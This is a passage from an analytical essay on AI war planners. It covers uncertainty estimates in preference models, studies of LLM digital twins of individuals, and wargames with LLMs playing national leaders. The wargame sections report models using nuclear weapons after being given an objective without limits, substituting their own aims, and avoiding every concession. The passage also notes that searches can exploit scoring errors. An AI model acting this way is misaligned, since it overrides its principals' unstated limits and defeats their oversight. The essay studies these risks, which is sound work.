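$$-\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-s_k/\tau}\right)$$

where a smaller $\tau$ means more caution. As $\tau$ grows, the result approaches the average score, and as it shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the average minus the variance divided by $2\tau$, which is the penalty for disagreement.

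Suppose ten members score three plans. Eight give Plan A a score of 3 and two give it −3. All ten give Plan B a score of 1 and Plan C a score of 3. But Plan C would kill many refugees, whom no member can represent, and its true value to the leaders is −3.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.8 | 1 | 3 |
| Mild caution ($\tau = 10$) | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Strong caution ($\tau = 1$) | −1.4 | 1 | 3 |
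| Lowest score | −3 | 1 | 3 |

Caution works as intended on Plan A, which divides the ensemble's members. With enough caution, the planner prefers Plan B to Plan A, and a staff officer would want to know why two members objected to Plan A. But every rule recommends Plan C over both.

The spread is also hard to estimate from a few members. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members, the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. Reducing this error to 20% would take 51 members. A search can exploit these errors too. If scores follow a bell curve, about 9% of plans scored by five members will show less than half their true spread by chance. A planner that penalises disagreement would favour these plans, and there would be about 90 of them among 1,000.

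Still, penalties can prevent many bad choices when the ensemble members' errors are independent. Banerjee and colleagues simulate a choice among three options in which the worst option has the least reliable score. A system that ignored this unreliability did worse than random choice 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for one that allowed for it. They also trained a small language model, GPT-2, 80 times with a penalty for uncertainty and 80 times without. The penalty cut the chance of ending up worse than the original model from 29% to 5%, with no significant change in average quality.

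Their theory assumes that each score is the true value plus an independent random error that averages zero. A consistent bias, such as scoring texts higher for containing lists, breaks this assumption. In six further experiments, other language models supplied a range of scores for each text, and the researchers defined the true score as the middle of the range. The penalty reduced the risk in all six, but this definition guaranteed that each range was centred on the true score, and a planner's ranges would have no such guarantee.

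A Bayesian final layer avoids some of the weaknesses of small ensembles because it calculates uncertainty directly from the training data. The base model turns each outcome into a list of numbers, or features, $z$. In *RewardUQ*, the uncertainty of the score is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

where the matrix $H$ records how much the outcomes in past choices differed on each feature, plus a small constant. If past choices varied a lot along the features of a new outcome, $u$ is small. If they never did, $u$ is large.

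This could help with the earlier example of leaders who had only defended allies that supplied oil. Suppose the record has 39 choices, all with both an alliance and oil at stake, each feature counts as 1 when present, and the constant is 0.01. For another ally with oil, $u$ is about 0.16. For an ally without oil, it is about 7, which is large enough to make almost any preference plausible. The planner would have a good reason to ask, even though its best guess might be confident.

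The warning depends on how well the base model represents a crisis. If it represents alliances and oil as one feature, "important partner", the ally without oil will look like all the others. If no feature captures the refugees in Plan C, the formula cannot detect that their presence is new, although a base model trained on a wide range of text would probably represent refugees in some form.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use conformal prediction instead, so their guarantee holds only if the cases are exchangeable. Their model predicts a series of cut-off points in the ratings people would give an answer, such as the median. They use held-out ratings to decide how many neighbouring intervals between these points to combine, so that the resulting range contains the actual rating 90% of the time. A wide range indicates an unreliable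 score.

They tested on three datasets whether the range could identify reliable scores. For each method, they kept the half of the cases with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in ratings the method's predictions explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate (random half) | 36% | 56% | 85% |
| Ensemble | 40% | 63% | 88% |
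| Best other method on each dataset | 53% | 77% | 96% |
| Pan and colleagues | 54% | 79% | 99% |

The method did clearly better than an ensemble but only slightly better than the best alternatives. Pan and colleagues propose giving less weight to uncertain scores when training a chatbot, but their reported experiments don't test this. They also warn that the method may become unreliable under severe distribution shift, because the calibration data come from the same distribution as the training data.

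A wide range also doesn't show whether the cabinet is divided or the crisis is unfamiliar. The planner should probably ask in both cases, but an unfamiliar crisis is also a reason to doubt the rest of its model, so staff would want to know which they faced.

### What disagreement can flag

If an ensemble's members disagree about a plan, the record and the training method have not settled the plan's value, and the planner should usually ask. Agreement is much weaker evidence. Suppose a planner is wrong about its leaders' aims in 20% of novel crises, and the ensemble's members visibly disagree in half of the crises where it is wrong and in 10% of those where it is right. Disagreement then raises the chance that the planner is wrong to 56%, while agreement lowers it only to 12%, which is still above the 5% at which the planner should ask.

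Agreement would justify acting without asking only if disagreement caught more than about 81% of the planner's errors. Nothing in these experiments suggests that it would. Gleave and Irving found a correlation of 0.36, but only for familiar summaries. In the tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, the ensemble members agreed on the answers that a search for high scores had pushed furthest from the data.

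Ensembles are least useful when leaders' aims have changed in a crisis that looks familiar. The models in an ensemble all learned from the same old decisions, so their predictions will agree on the old aims.

Designers could make agreement more informative by making the members differ more. They could build the members from different developers' language models, give them different histories of the same crises, and have separate teams draw up the lists of features and possible aims. Developers train many large models on much of the same text, so even this variety might be smaller than it looks. *UMM-RM* describes averaging the weights of several preference models into one as a way to improve reliability on unfamiliar data. The planner would then need less computation, but designers would have no disagreement to observe.

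Staff might also learn more from competing plans than from a spread of 0.016. Each member could run its own search and recommend a plan, and staff could check whether all five plans cross the border or spare the enemy's capital. Each member could then score the others' plans. Eisenstein and colleagues found that models with different pretraining gave much lower scores to one another's top choices than to their own. A plan rated highly only by the member that recommended it is probably overrated.

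Designers could test such a flag on a kind of crisis left out of the training data, as they would a detector for unfamiliar inputs. They would let the planner search for plans in those crises and, when the recommended plan conflicted with what the leaders had wanted, count how often the ensemble's members disagreed. They would need many such cases to show a catch rate of 81%, and even a good result would apply only to crises about as unfamiliar as those left out.

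## Studies that try to predict particular people

The preference models in the last section learned from the pooled choices of many people, but a planner has to predict the choices of specific individuals, including a president and perhaps a dozen ministers and advisers. Researchers have tested how well language models can predict individual ordinary people. They give a model, which they call a digital twin, detailed information about one real person, then ask it new questions and compare its answers with that person's own.

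### The Columbia study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test so far. The researchers, mostly from Columbia University, invited back people who had already spent an average of nearly two and a half hours answering over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Of these, 1,784 took part across 19 new studies on subjects such as politics, privacy and hiring by algorithm. GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers and responded to the new questions as that person. The researchers had registered all 19 studies in advance, with 164 outcomes to compare.

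The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average miss, with each miss expressed as a share of the answer scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the miss is one sixth of the range and the accuracy is 0.833. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers, which shows how well the twins captured differences between people.

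| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy was 0.748, but a model with no information about the person achieved almost nine tenths of the improvement over random answers. On a seven-point scale, the person's earlier answers reduced the average error from about 1.6 points to 1.5. The difference between full twins and twins with only demographic facts was not statistically significant.

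A model can be accurate without knowing anything about particular people, because people often give similar answers. Suppose a third of people answer 3, a third 4 and a third 5. A model that answers 4 for everyone has an accuracy of 0.89, though it cannot tell them apart.

The earlier answers improved the correlation more. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Twins with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but the full twins get the order right. Still, a correlation of 0.197 is weak. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, twins with that correlation would correctly pick which of two people scores higher about 56% of the time, versus 50% by guessing.

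A planner mostly needs to estimate how strong a leader's trait is, rather than how the leader ranks against other people. Even if a president tolerates more casualties than most politicians, he may not accept 5,000.

The study also suggests a test that a planner's designers could easily forget. If the planner predicts 75% of a president's decisions, they should check how many it predicts when its record of that president is replaced with "a typical head of government". If it still predicts 74%, the record has added very little, and the planner has no basis for being more confident about this president than about a stranger in the same office.

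A better language model might help, though not by itself. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.232. Much stronger models have appeared since. But the researchers also trained XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, on up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict. Although it also had the same 500 earlier answers about each person, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The earlier answers may have contained little information about the new ones.

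The twins matched the correlation of an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people's answers, even though the twins were given no one's answers to the new questions. That ability is the reason a designer would want a language model for novel crises.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways the twins misrepresented people. The most basic is that the twins stayed too close to the underlying model. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was 17.5% of the scale away from the generic model's answer, but 25.2% away from the answer of the person it was supposed to imitate.

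The twins also relied on stereotypes. Their answers differed by only 13.2% of the scale from those of a model given just the 14 demographic facts. For a planner, the equivalent would be a model of the president that mostly reflects his party, age and office.

Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Heads of government are usually educated and well-off, but not always moderate. Correlations were also lower on political questions. The twins' answers had a political slant of their own, and showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than the answers of the people they modelled. A planner with a similar bias might overestimate how willing its leaders are to let it decide.

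The fifth distortion, excess rationality, is probably the most dangerous in a war planner. On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge that the people they modelled lacked. The twins also failed to reproduce the compromise effect, in which people favour an option because it lies between two others. This effect could matter to a planner because military staffs often present leaders with three options.

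Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found similar errors in other models using the same 500-question dataset. In a guessing task where the best strategy is to always pick the likelier outcome, 30% of people and all of the models did so. The vaccine question tests whether people judge harm from acting more severely than harm from doing nothing. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but twins based on five of the models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

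A president might likewise refuse a strike that would kill 20 civilians, even if his staff expect 30 to die without it. A planner that shared the twins' bias would confidently predict approval. It could also mistake a past error of his for a deliberate choice. The leader in the earlier example, for instance, may have declined to escalate only because he misjudged the odds.

Leaders have advisers and briefings, which should correct some of the errors that people make in surveys, but Truman's government had both when it dismissed China's warning in 1950. Newer models may become better at reproducing human error. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 effects that Zhang and Ma tested, while the other models reproduced between five and seven.

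Zhang and Ma also tested whether information about current events made the twins more accurate. They used surveys from the Covid-19 pandemic and told the models the date, the state of the pandemic or recent news. For three of the four models, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point, although the models usually recognised the dates and events. This doesn't prove that the twins failed to adapt, because people's own answers may not have depended much on the news. Still, in a novel crisis, a planner might describe the new situation correctly but predict what the president would have done a year earlier.

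### Why earlier results looked better

Two earlier studies reported much better results. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews, and reported a score of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes. Olivier Toubia and colleagues created the 500-question dataset that Peng and colleagues later used, and reported 88% on questions they had held back.

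Both figures are a twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency when answering the same questions again, usually two weeks later. This is reasonable, since nobody can expect a model to predict a person better than that person's own earlier answers do, but it makes the numbers look larger. Toubia and colleagues' twins were 72% accurate, which implies that people's own consistency was about 82%. On that scale, random answers, which were 62.9% accurate in the later study, would score about 77%.

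That does not explain everything, because the interviews in the interview study did add knowledge about individuals. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives that study's scores as 74% with demographic facts alone, 83% with interviews alone, and 86% with both interviews and survey answers. By contrast, the 500 answers in the Columbia study added almost nothing to accuracy.

The results probably differ because of how new the questions were. The earlier studies used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the language models' training data. Peng and colleagues add that, without the transcripts, outsiders cannot tell how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions. In their own study, the twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected) in a classic experiment, but not in a new one.

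Tests on famous crises would have the same weakness. Designers could leave the Cuban missile crisis out of a planner's own training data, but the language model it is built on would still have trained on books that describe what happened. A planner that correctly predicts the blockade may only be reproducing information from those books.

Kinzinger and Hartmann's own experiment shows how well twins can do when the test questions resemble the data they were built from. They built twins of 500 Germans from a long-running household survey, with more than 900 answers per person in 2023 alone, and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. The best accuracy was 78.8%, not much higher than in the Columbia study, but the best correlation was 0.590. Twins with that correlation would correctly pick which of two people gave the higher answer about 70% of the time. The comparison with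 Columbia is rough because the people, models and questions all differed. Still, a planner's designers would naturally test it on decisions held back from the archive it was built from, which resembles the German test, while using it in a novel crisis would be more like the new studies at Columbia.

In the German study, more information about a person helped, with diminishing returns, but it does not always help. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) compares digital twins by how well they reproduce differences between political parties. By that measure, GPT-5.4 initially did best with a summary of each person rather than a fuller history.

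Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, came closer to a planner's task by giving models people's Facebook posts and asking them to complete a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote them. The models' answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without any text, and longer samples did not reliably reduce error. The models often gave average scores to people whose actual scores were very high or low. When the researchers instead gave GPT-4 a person's actual personality scores, its answers were mostly consistent with them. So GPT-4 could answer as a personality it was given, but had trouble inferring one from ordinary writing. The four models in the study were old by late 2026, and stronger ones may infer more.

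### How confident the twins were

Most of these studies measured how accurate the twins were, but not whether their confidence matched their accuracy. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) uses "calibration" to mean correcting twins' answers with people's answers to other questions. This improved the twins' answers in every setting tested, but it does not correct their confidence. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) reports good results for twins that rated health messages, along with margins of error for each model's overall score, but a user cannot tell from those margins which individual predictions to doubt.

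Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, used the confidence of individual answers. They used a model to build twins of 88 people who take online surveys for pay. Each twin answered a question only if the model gave its chosen number a probability above 75%. Otherwise the question went to the person, much as a planner might ask its leaders. The twins answered 51% of the questions. On a seven-point scale, they were off by an average of 0.97 points on those questions, compared with 1.22 on all questions. This implies an average error of about 1.48 points on the questions left to people.

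The model's confidence was therefore useful for deciding when to ask, but it was almost certainly too high. If the answers above 75% had been calibrated, at least three quarters of them would have been exactly right. The rest would have had to miss by nearly four points on average to produce an overall miss of 0.97, which is hard to believe on a seven-point scale. The test questions covered the same six topics as those used to build the twins, so nobody knows whether the confidence would have fallen on a new topic.

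*AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to a twin. The system infers a 22-part profile of a user, including age and personality traits, from conversation. Its prediction sets contained the true value 92.1% to 97.6% of the time, against a target of 90%. This coverage is good, but it is for predictions of what a person is like, not what they will decide.

The system also updates each numerical trait with Bayes's rule, treating an estimate made with confidence $c$ as having a variance of $1 - c$. On a trait scored from 0 to 1, a single estimate at 97% confidence has a typical error of about 0.17. After five such estimates, the calculated error falls to about 0.08, on the assumption that the five are independent evidence. If a planner updated its model of a president in the same way after five speeches by one speechwriter, it could assign very high confidence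 to a trait that reflected only the speechwriter's style.

### Battlefield triage

In the Moment, the DARPA programme behind *ALIGN*, is the closest military test. It aims to build systems that people will trust with difficult decisions where experts disagree and no answer is objectively right (DARPA, *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*, 2022). The programme's manager, Matt Turek, ruled out fixed values for such systems partly because a commander's intent changes from one scenario to the next.

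Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 medical triage scenarios, in which a medic with too few supplies decides whom to treat first. The scenarios test six attributes, such as fairness, risk aversion and willingness to depart from protocol. The researchers prompted a language model to show a high or low value of one attribute. To make its choices more consistent, they asked for five answers with the high setting and five with the low one, and counted answers from the opposite setting as votes against an option. The best model's accuracy rose from about 50% to 83% for high settings and 86% for low ones.

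These scenarios were easier than real decisions because the researchers designed the options to make it easy to see which attribute each one expressed, which is rarely true of a president's options. Background facts were also a much poorer guide than values. When *ALIGN* adjusted models to a respondent's region, education or income in opinion surveys, the largest model's average accuracy rose only from 58.6% to 58.8%.

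The programme then tested matched AI systems on military medical staff. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results for 64 participants from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army. Each participant first made a series of triage decisions, which the researchers used to measure attributes such as how much the person favoured members of their own unit or put their own safety first. The participants then saw decisions by AI systems that matched their attributes to different degrees, and rated how much they trusted each system.

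A closer match predicted higher trust, but only weakly. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several, so the closeness of the match explained about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to delegate to either a matched system or an unadjusted one, they chose the matched system 85% of the time. These results are compatible, because a small but consistent advantage can decide a choice between two systems without greatly affecting how highly people rate either one.

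The results are encouraging for matching a system to a particular decision-maker, but McVay and colleagues measured trust and willingness to delegate, not whether a system's confidence is accurate in unfamiliar situations. A medic who has agreed with a system's decisions in ordinary triage may well leave it in charge in an unprecedented situation. A poorly calibrated system that has been matched to its user could therefore be more dangerous than an unadjusted one, because people would be more inclined to rely on it.

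The researchers also put people through a more realistic, somewhat less familiar emergency in virtual reality. The attributes measured from written questions predicted whom they treated first and whom they evacuated. But the scene was still a triage problem. The method also assumes that a person's attributes stay the same, so it would not detect that a medic had become much more cautious after losing a patient.

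### The CIA's simulated leaders

The CIA has applied a similar idea to political leaders. The New York Times' *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* reported in January 2025 that the agency had spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Analysts had long used secret and public information to write profiles that help predict such leaders' behaviour, and the chatbot now helps with that work.

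The report gives no accuracy figures, and the CIA does not appear to have published any. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply it had built the chatbot. Futurism noted that the report did not specify how formally the CIA had deployed the chatbot or who had helped to develop it. No public information shows whether the chatbot gives a confidence level with its answers, or whether anyone has compared its predictions with what the leaders went on to do.

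When a chatbot imitates a leader, its claims are harder for intelligence analysts to trace to a source than those in a written profile. Mulchandani told reporters that analysts must be able to identify where information comes from "with absolute certainty", according to Fortune (2024). An analyst can trace a claim in a written profile to an intercepted call or a speech. A chatbot's statement, in a leader's voice, that he would never give up a province may come from his speeches, from commentary about him, or from general patterns the model learned about how such leaders talk.

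In *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that it cannot wait for a risk-free approach. This may be sensible for a tool that only helps analysts prepare, because other people check the result. A planner that acts on its prediction of a leader would need much stronger evidence.

### How leaders differ from survey participants

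The correlation of 0.2 may not hold for presidents. Leaders leave far more text than any survey participant, and language models have already trained on much of it. Their decisions also pass through cabinets, laws and alliances, which may make them easier to predict than one person's rating of a news story. The Columbia result shows that a long personal record added little on new questions, but it does not show how predictable leaders are.

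But most of that text is strategic. A survey participant has little reason to mislead a researcher about risk, whereas a president speaks to influence voters, allies and enemies. The operational code studies of Carter and Bush relied on such speeches. Private minutes and messages would be better evidence, and a planner might have access to those of its own leaders. Those leaders could also answer a long questionnaire, though a president might be reluctant to write down what he would concede.

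A leader also makes few comparable decisions. Legislators are an easier case because they vote hundreds of times on the record. In the Spectator in July 2026, Garely described American researchers who had built digital twins of members of Congress and used them to predict votes and identify who might break with their party. These twins should be compared with the simple guess that everyone follows the party line. That guess is correct most of the time, so a twin is useful only if it can predict the defections.

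A war decision may also depend on several people. A president, a defence minister and an ally's leader might all have to agree. If a planner is right about each of them 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right about all three only 51% of the time.

Designers could test whether a planner has learned anything about a particular president by recording two predictions before each decision, one based on his full record and one for a generic president of the same party. Suppose only the prediction from his full record is right in 15% of decisions and only the generic one is right in 5%, so that the record improves accuracy by ten percentage points. Designers would then need about 145 decisions for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A president at war might approve or refuse that many strikes within months, but he will choose the aim of a war only a few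 times in his career.

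## Language models in simulated crises

Presidents rarely choose war aims, so researchers also use wargames, which can produce many decisions about invented crises. In some recent games, language models play the national leaders. These games show what a model does when nobody has told it what its side wants.

For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran three versions of a game between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first, the AI players set their own agendas and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned into a nuclear war.

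As described, Red's instruction specified an outcome but not which means were off limits. A president who gave a human staff the same instruction would probably expect them to know that nuclear weapons were ruled out. Red's model either did not supply that limit or gave it less weight than the objective.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends on the objectives in a game rather than on the models' disposition, but they warn that a few runs of three versions cannot establish the cause. Their game differed from the best-known earlier study, by Kenneth Payne, in at least two ways. It began without specified goals, and the players described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. An experiment with all four combinations (goals or no goals, free moves or a menu), each run perhaps 50 times, would help separate their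 effects.

### Nuclear crises between models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities. It then forecast the opponent's next move and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, it announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

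At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The rules may have encouraged this by awarding territory to the side that escalated further. The models were also told in one scenario that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that whoever struck first would probably survive.

Payne assumed that the models would pursue their state's security, but the code did not make this aim explicit, and the models supplied different ones. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that its objective was to preserve the alliance's credibility while "keeping nuclear thresholds distant". In another, Claude accepted a high risk of escalation because looking like a declining power would end its leader's personal legacy and the state's global dominance.

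Those statements come from different scenarios, but the models also behaved differently within a single scenario. In a dispute about alliance credibility, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against major cities in a 16-turn game of the same scenario. If designers replaced a planner's language model with another company's, the planner might therefore pursue different aims under the same orders, even though nothing about its leaders had changed.

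In every game, all three models avoided the eight options, out of 30, that involved some concession or withdrawal. The most accommodating move they made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. A planner built on these models might never have shown Kennedy the trade over missiles in Turkey, and an ensemble of all three would probably have omitted it too.

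### How accurate the forecasts were

Each option had a number that the players could not see, with 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Payne used these numbers to measure how far each forecast was from the opponent's actual move.

| Model | Average error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
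| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

These results look respectable for a game with 30 options, but the scale overstates the accuracy of some forecasts. Limited air strikes score 60 and all-out conventional war scores 100, so a model that predicted strikes when war followed would count as within 50 points. But near the top of the scale, neighbouring options are at least 50 points apart, so a forecast that was off by one step could count as a miss.

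The worst errors came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when there was no deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of those games, but it used them in every game that had one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

After GPT-5.2 had held back for many turns, its opponents underestimated how far it would escalate. In one game limited to 12 turns, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 and predicted a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened major cities and won. In another game, Gemini predicted a nuclear threat, but GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which the game's random accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war.

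Both losing models had described the danger. Claude wrote that desperation might override its opponent's limits on nuclear use, and Gemini wrote that repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but neither changed its forecast enough. A planner's designers could show staff any passage in which the planner names a specific way its prediction could fail, however confident the prediction is. But models may mention such risks on most turns, and Payne does not count how often they did so when nothing happened.

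The confidence ratings are the study's closest evidence on calibration, but Payne does not report how often forecasts at each level were right. Readers therefore cannot tell whether forecasts rated "high" were right 95% or 60% of the time, or whether they were right more often than low-confidence ones. The models also rated their own forecasting ability. Payne discusses those ratings mainly through quotations, including one in which GPT-5.2 wrote that it could calibrate its uncertainty but had not become better at predicting.

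Payne has published the full results, so another researcher could calculate the missing figures. An overall average would still show little about deadlines, because the 12 deadline games produced only 24 final-turn forecasts, out of about 650 forecasts in the tournament. Even if all 24 were wrong and made with complete confidence, they would add less than four percentage points to the average gap.

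Unlike a planner's own leaders, the opponents in these games had reasons to deceive. GPT-5.2's change under a deadline is still a useful example of behavior changing in new circumstances, because its earlier moves accurately showed how it behaved when it had plenty of time.

### Models and people

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games between language models produce data about language models, not about the people who would fight a war. Panda and Reddie see a wargame as a way to study human judgment under pressure, and much of its value comes from asking the players afterwards why they decided as they did. They also think the models' escalation is unsurprising, because models learn from the available writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to end a war after limited nuclear use.

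I think they are right about the data, but a planner is a language model or is built around one, so its designers also need data about models. They need to know whether the planner will treat "resolve the dispute on our terms" as permission to use nuclear weapons. Games between models can reveal this, but finding out whether the leaders would agree requires evidence about people.

A few studies have compared models with people. According to Payne's summary of one, a 2024 wargame study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were also highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and they failed to capture meaningful differences between players. The last finding is the most worrying for an AI war planner, which has to distinguish one president from another.

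Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions as groups of students in American university courses. Three simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic, had two rounds each, and a fourth, about an American wildfire, had one. In each round, a group picked one economic, one security and one political action for each country or organisation. The table shows how often each model picked the same action as the students.

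| Model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each menu had three to six actions, so random guessing would have matched the students between 17% and 33% of the time. By the second round, no model was clearly better than random guessing.

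Two features of the design may explain much of the drop in agreement between rounds, so it may not show that models become worse at matching people's choices as a crisis develops. The students saw and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas the models had to answer for both rounds at once. The wildfire simulation, which had the highest agreement, also counted only towards the first round. A fairer test would give the models the first-round results and compare the same simulations in both rounds.

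An ensemble of different companies' models, as suggested earlier, would at least produce visible disagreement, because the six models in the study agreed only moderately. They scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet their explanations were similar and emphasized stability and cooperation, even though every model chose more severe actions in the second round. Staff who read only a planner's explanations might think its aims were milder than its plans suggested.

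### An adversary that was too rational

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and other senior officers from NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, an old model by late 2026, which acted as Russia. The simulated crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, escorted by naval ships, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

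The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found much of the play realistic. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, protested at the UN, banned exports of Arctic oil and staged media footage to make the boarding look like aggression. The attachés then disagreed among themselves about whether to continue.

But the experts thought the model was too logical and measured, like the digital twins that were more rational than the people they imitated. It never made a direct nuclear threat or did anything that looked emotional or disproportionate. The institute's instructions gave Vladimir Putin's regime the most weight in each decision but did not describe his tolerance for risk, his style or what might provoke him. They also penalized escalation.

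The model's individual moves made sense, but their purpose was often unclear. For example, it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that had no apparent connection to any Russian goal. Wolfe recommends setting an objective at the start of the game and having the model explain which alternatives it rejected and why. That would make its play easier to check, though real leaders' objectives may change, as the 2026 war with Iran showed.

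The institute had no Russian leaders to compare the model with, so it had to use expert opinion instead, and Wolfe acknowledges that such behaviour is hard to validate. A planner's designers are better placed to validate it, because their own leaders could review its choices and say which ones they would have made.

The model that played Russia was too cautious, while Payne's models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game. Both behaviours matched the incentives their designers had set. This fits League and Dawson's suggestion that objectives matter most, though the models and scenarios also differed. Designers could therefore easily mistake the effects of their own scoring rules for a planner's understanding of its leaders.

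### Precise weights in the Greenland simulation

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, tried to measure what models value. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over American pressure to acquire Greenland. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, such as a cooperative offer, economic pressure or a concession. Adl and Williams then worked backwards from the choices, assuming that each action's score was

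$$\alpha G + \beta R - \gamma I - \delta N - \eta L$$

$G$ is the player's own gain, $R$ measures reciprocity (returning good or bad treatment), $I$ is the inequality between players, $N$ indicates a broken norm, and $L$ indicates a broken commitment. The Greek letters are the weights to estimate. A player is more likely to choose an action with a higher score, as in the rule of Jeon and colleagues. The table gives two of the weights for four models, with 95% confidence intervals.

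| Model | Weight on own gain ($\alpha$) | Weight against breaking norms ($\delta$) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.55 (4.35 to 4.75) | 4.64 (4.36 to 5.00) |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.82 (4.59 to 5.00) | 1.89 (1.73 to 2.03) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5.00 (5.00 to 5.00) | 0.56 (0.45 to 0.65) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.19 (2.09 to 2.30) | −1.17 (−1.22 to −1.12) |

The intervals are narrow because each model made about 9,000 to 10,600 moves. They show how much the estimates would vary if Adl and Williams drew a new sample of moves from the same models in the same game. Running four times as many games would roughly halve the intervals' width.

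More games would not bring the weights closer to those of a real leader. Suppose a president's true weight against breaking norms is 2 on this scale. The estimate for Claude would then be 2.64 too high, and it would still be about that far off after a million games. The weights for Claude and Kimi both have narrow intervals but opposite signs, so at most one of them could describe the same president. Adl and Williams say that language models are not real leaders and that they had no people play the game for comparison.

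The intervals may not accurately describe even the models. Each set of weights pools all six roles, so it averages a model's choices as the United States with its choices as Denmark and Russia. When Adl and Williams tested their method on artificial data with known weights, its estimates were typically off by 56% to 106% of the range of the true values, depending on the weight. They therefore advise readers to rely on the signs and rankings of the weights rather than their size. Mistral's interval has zero width because the software capped weights at 5.

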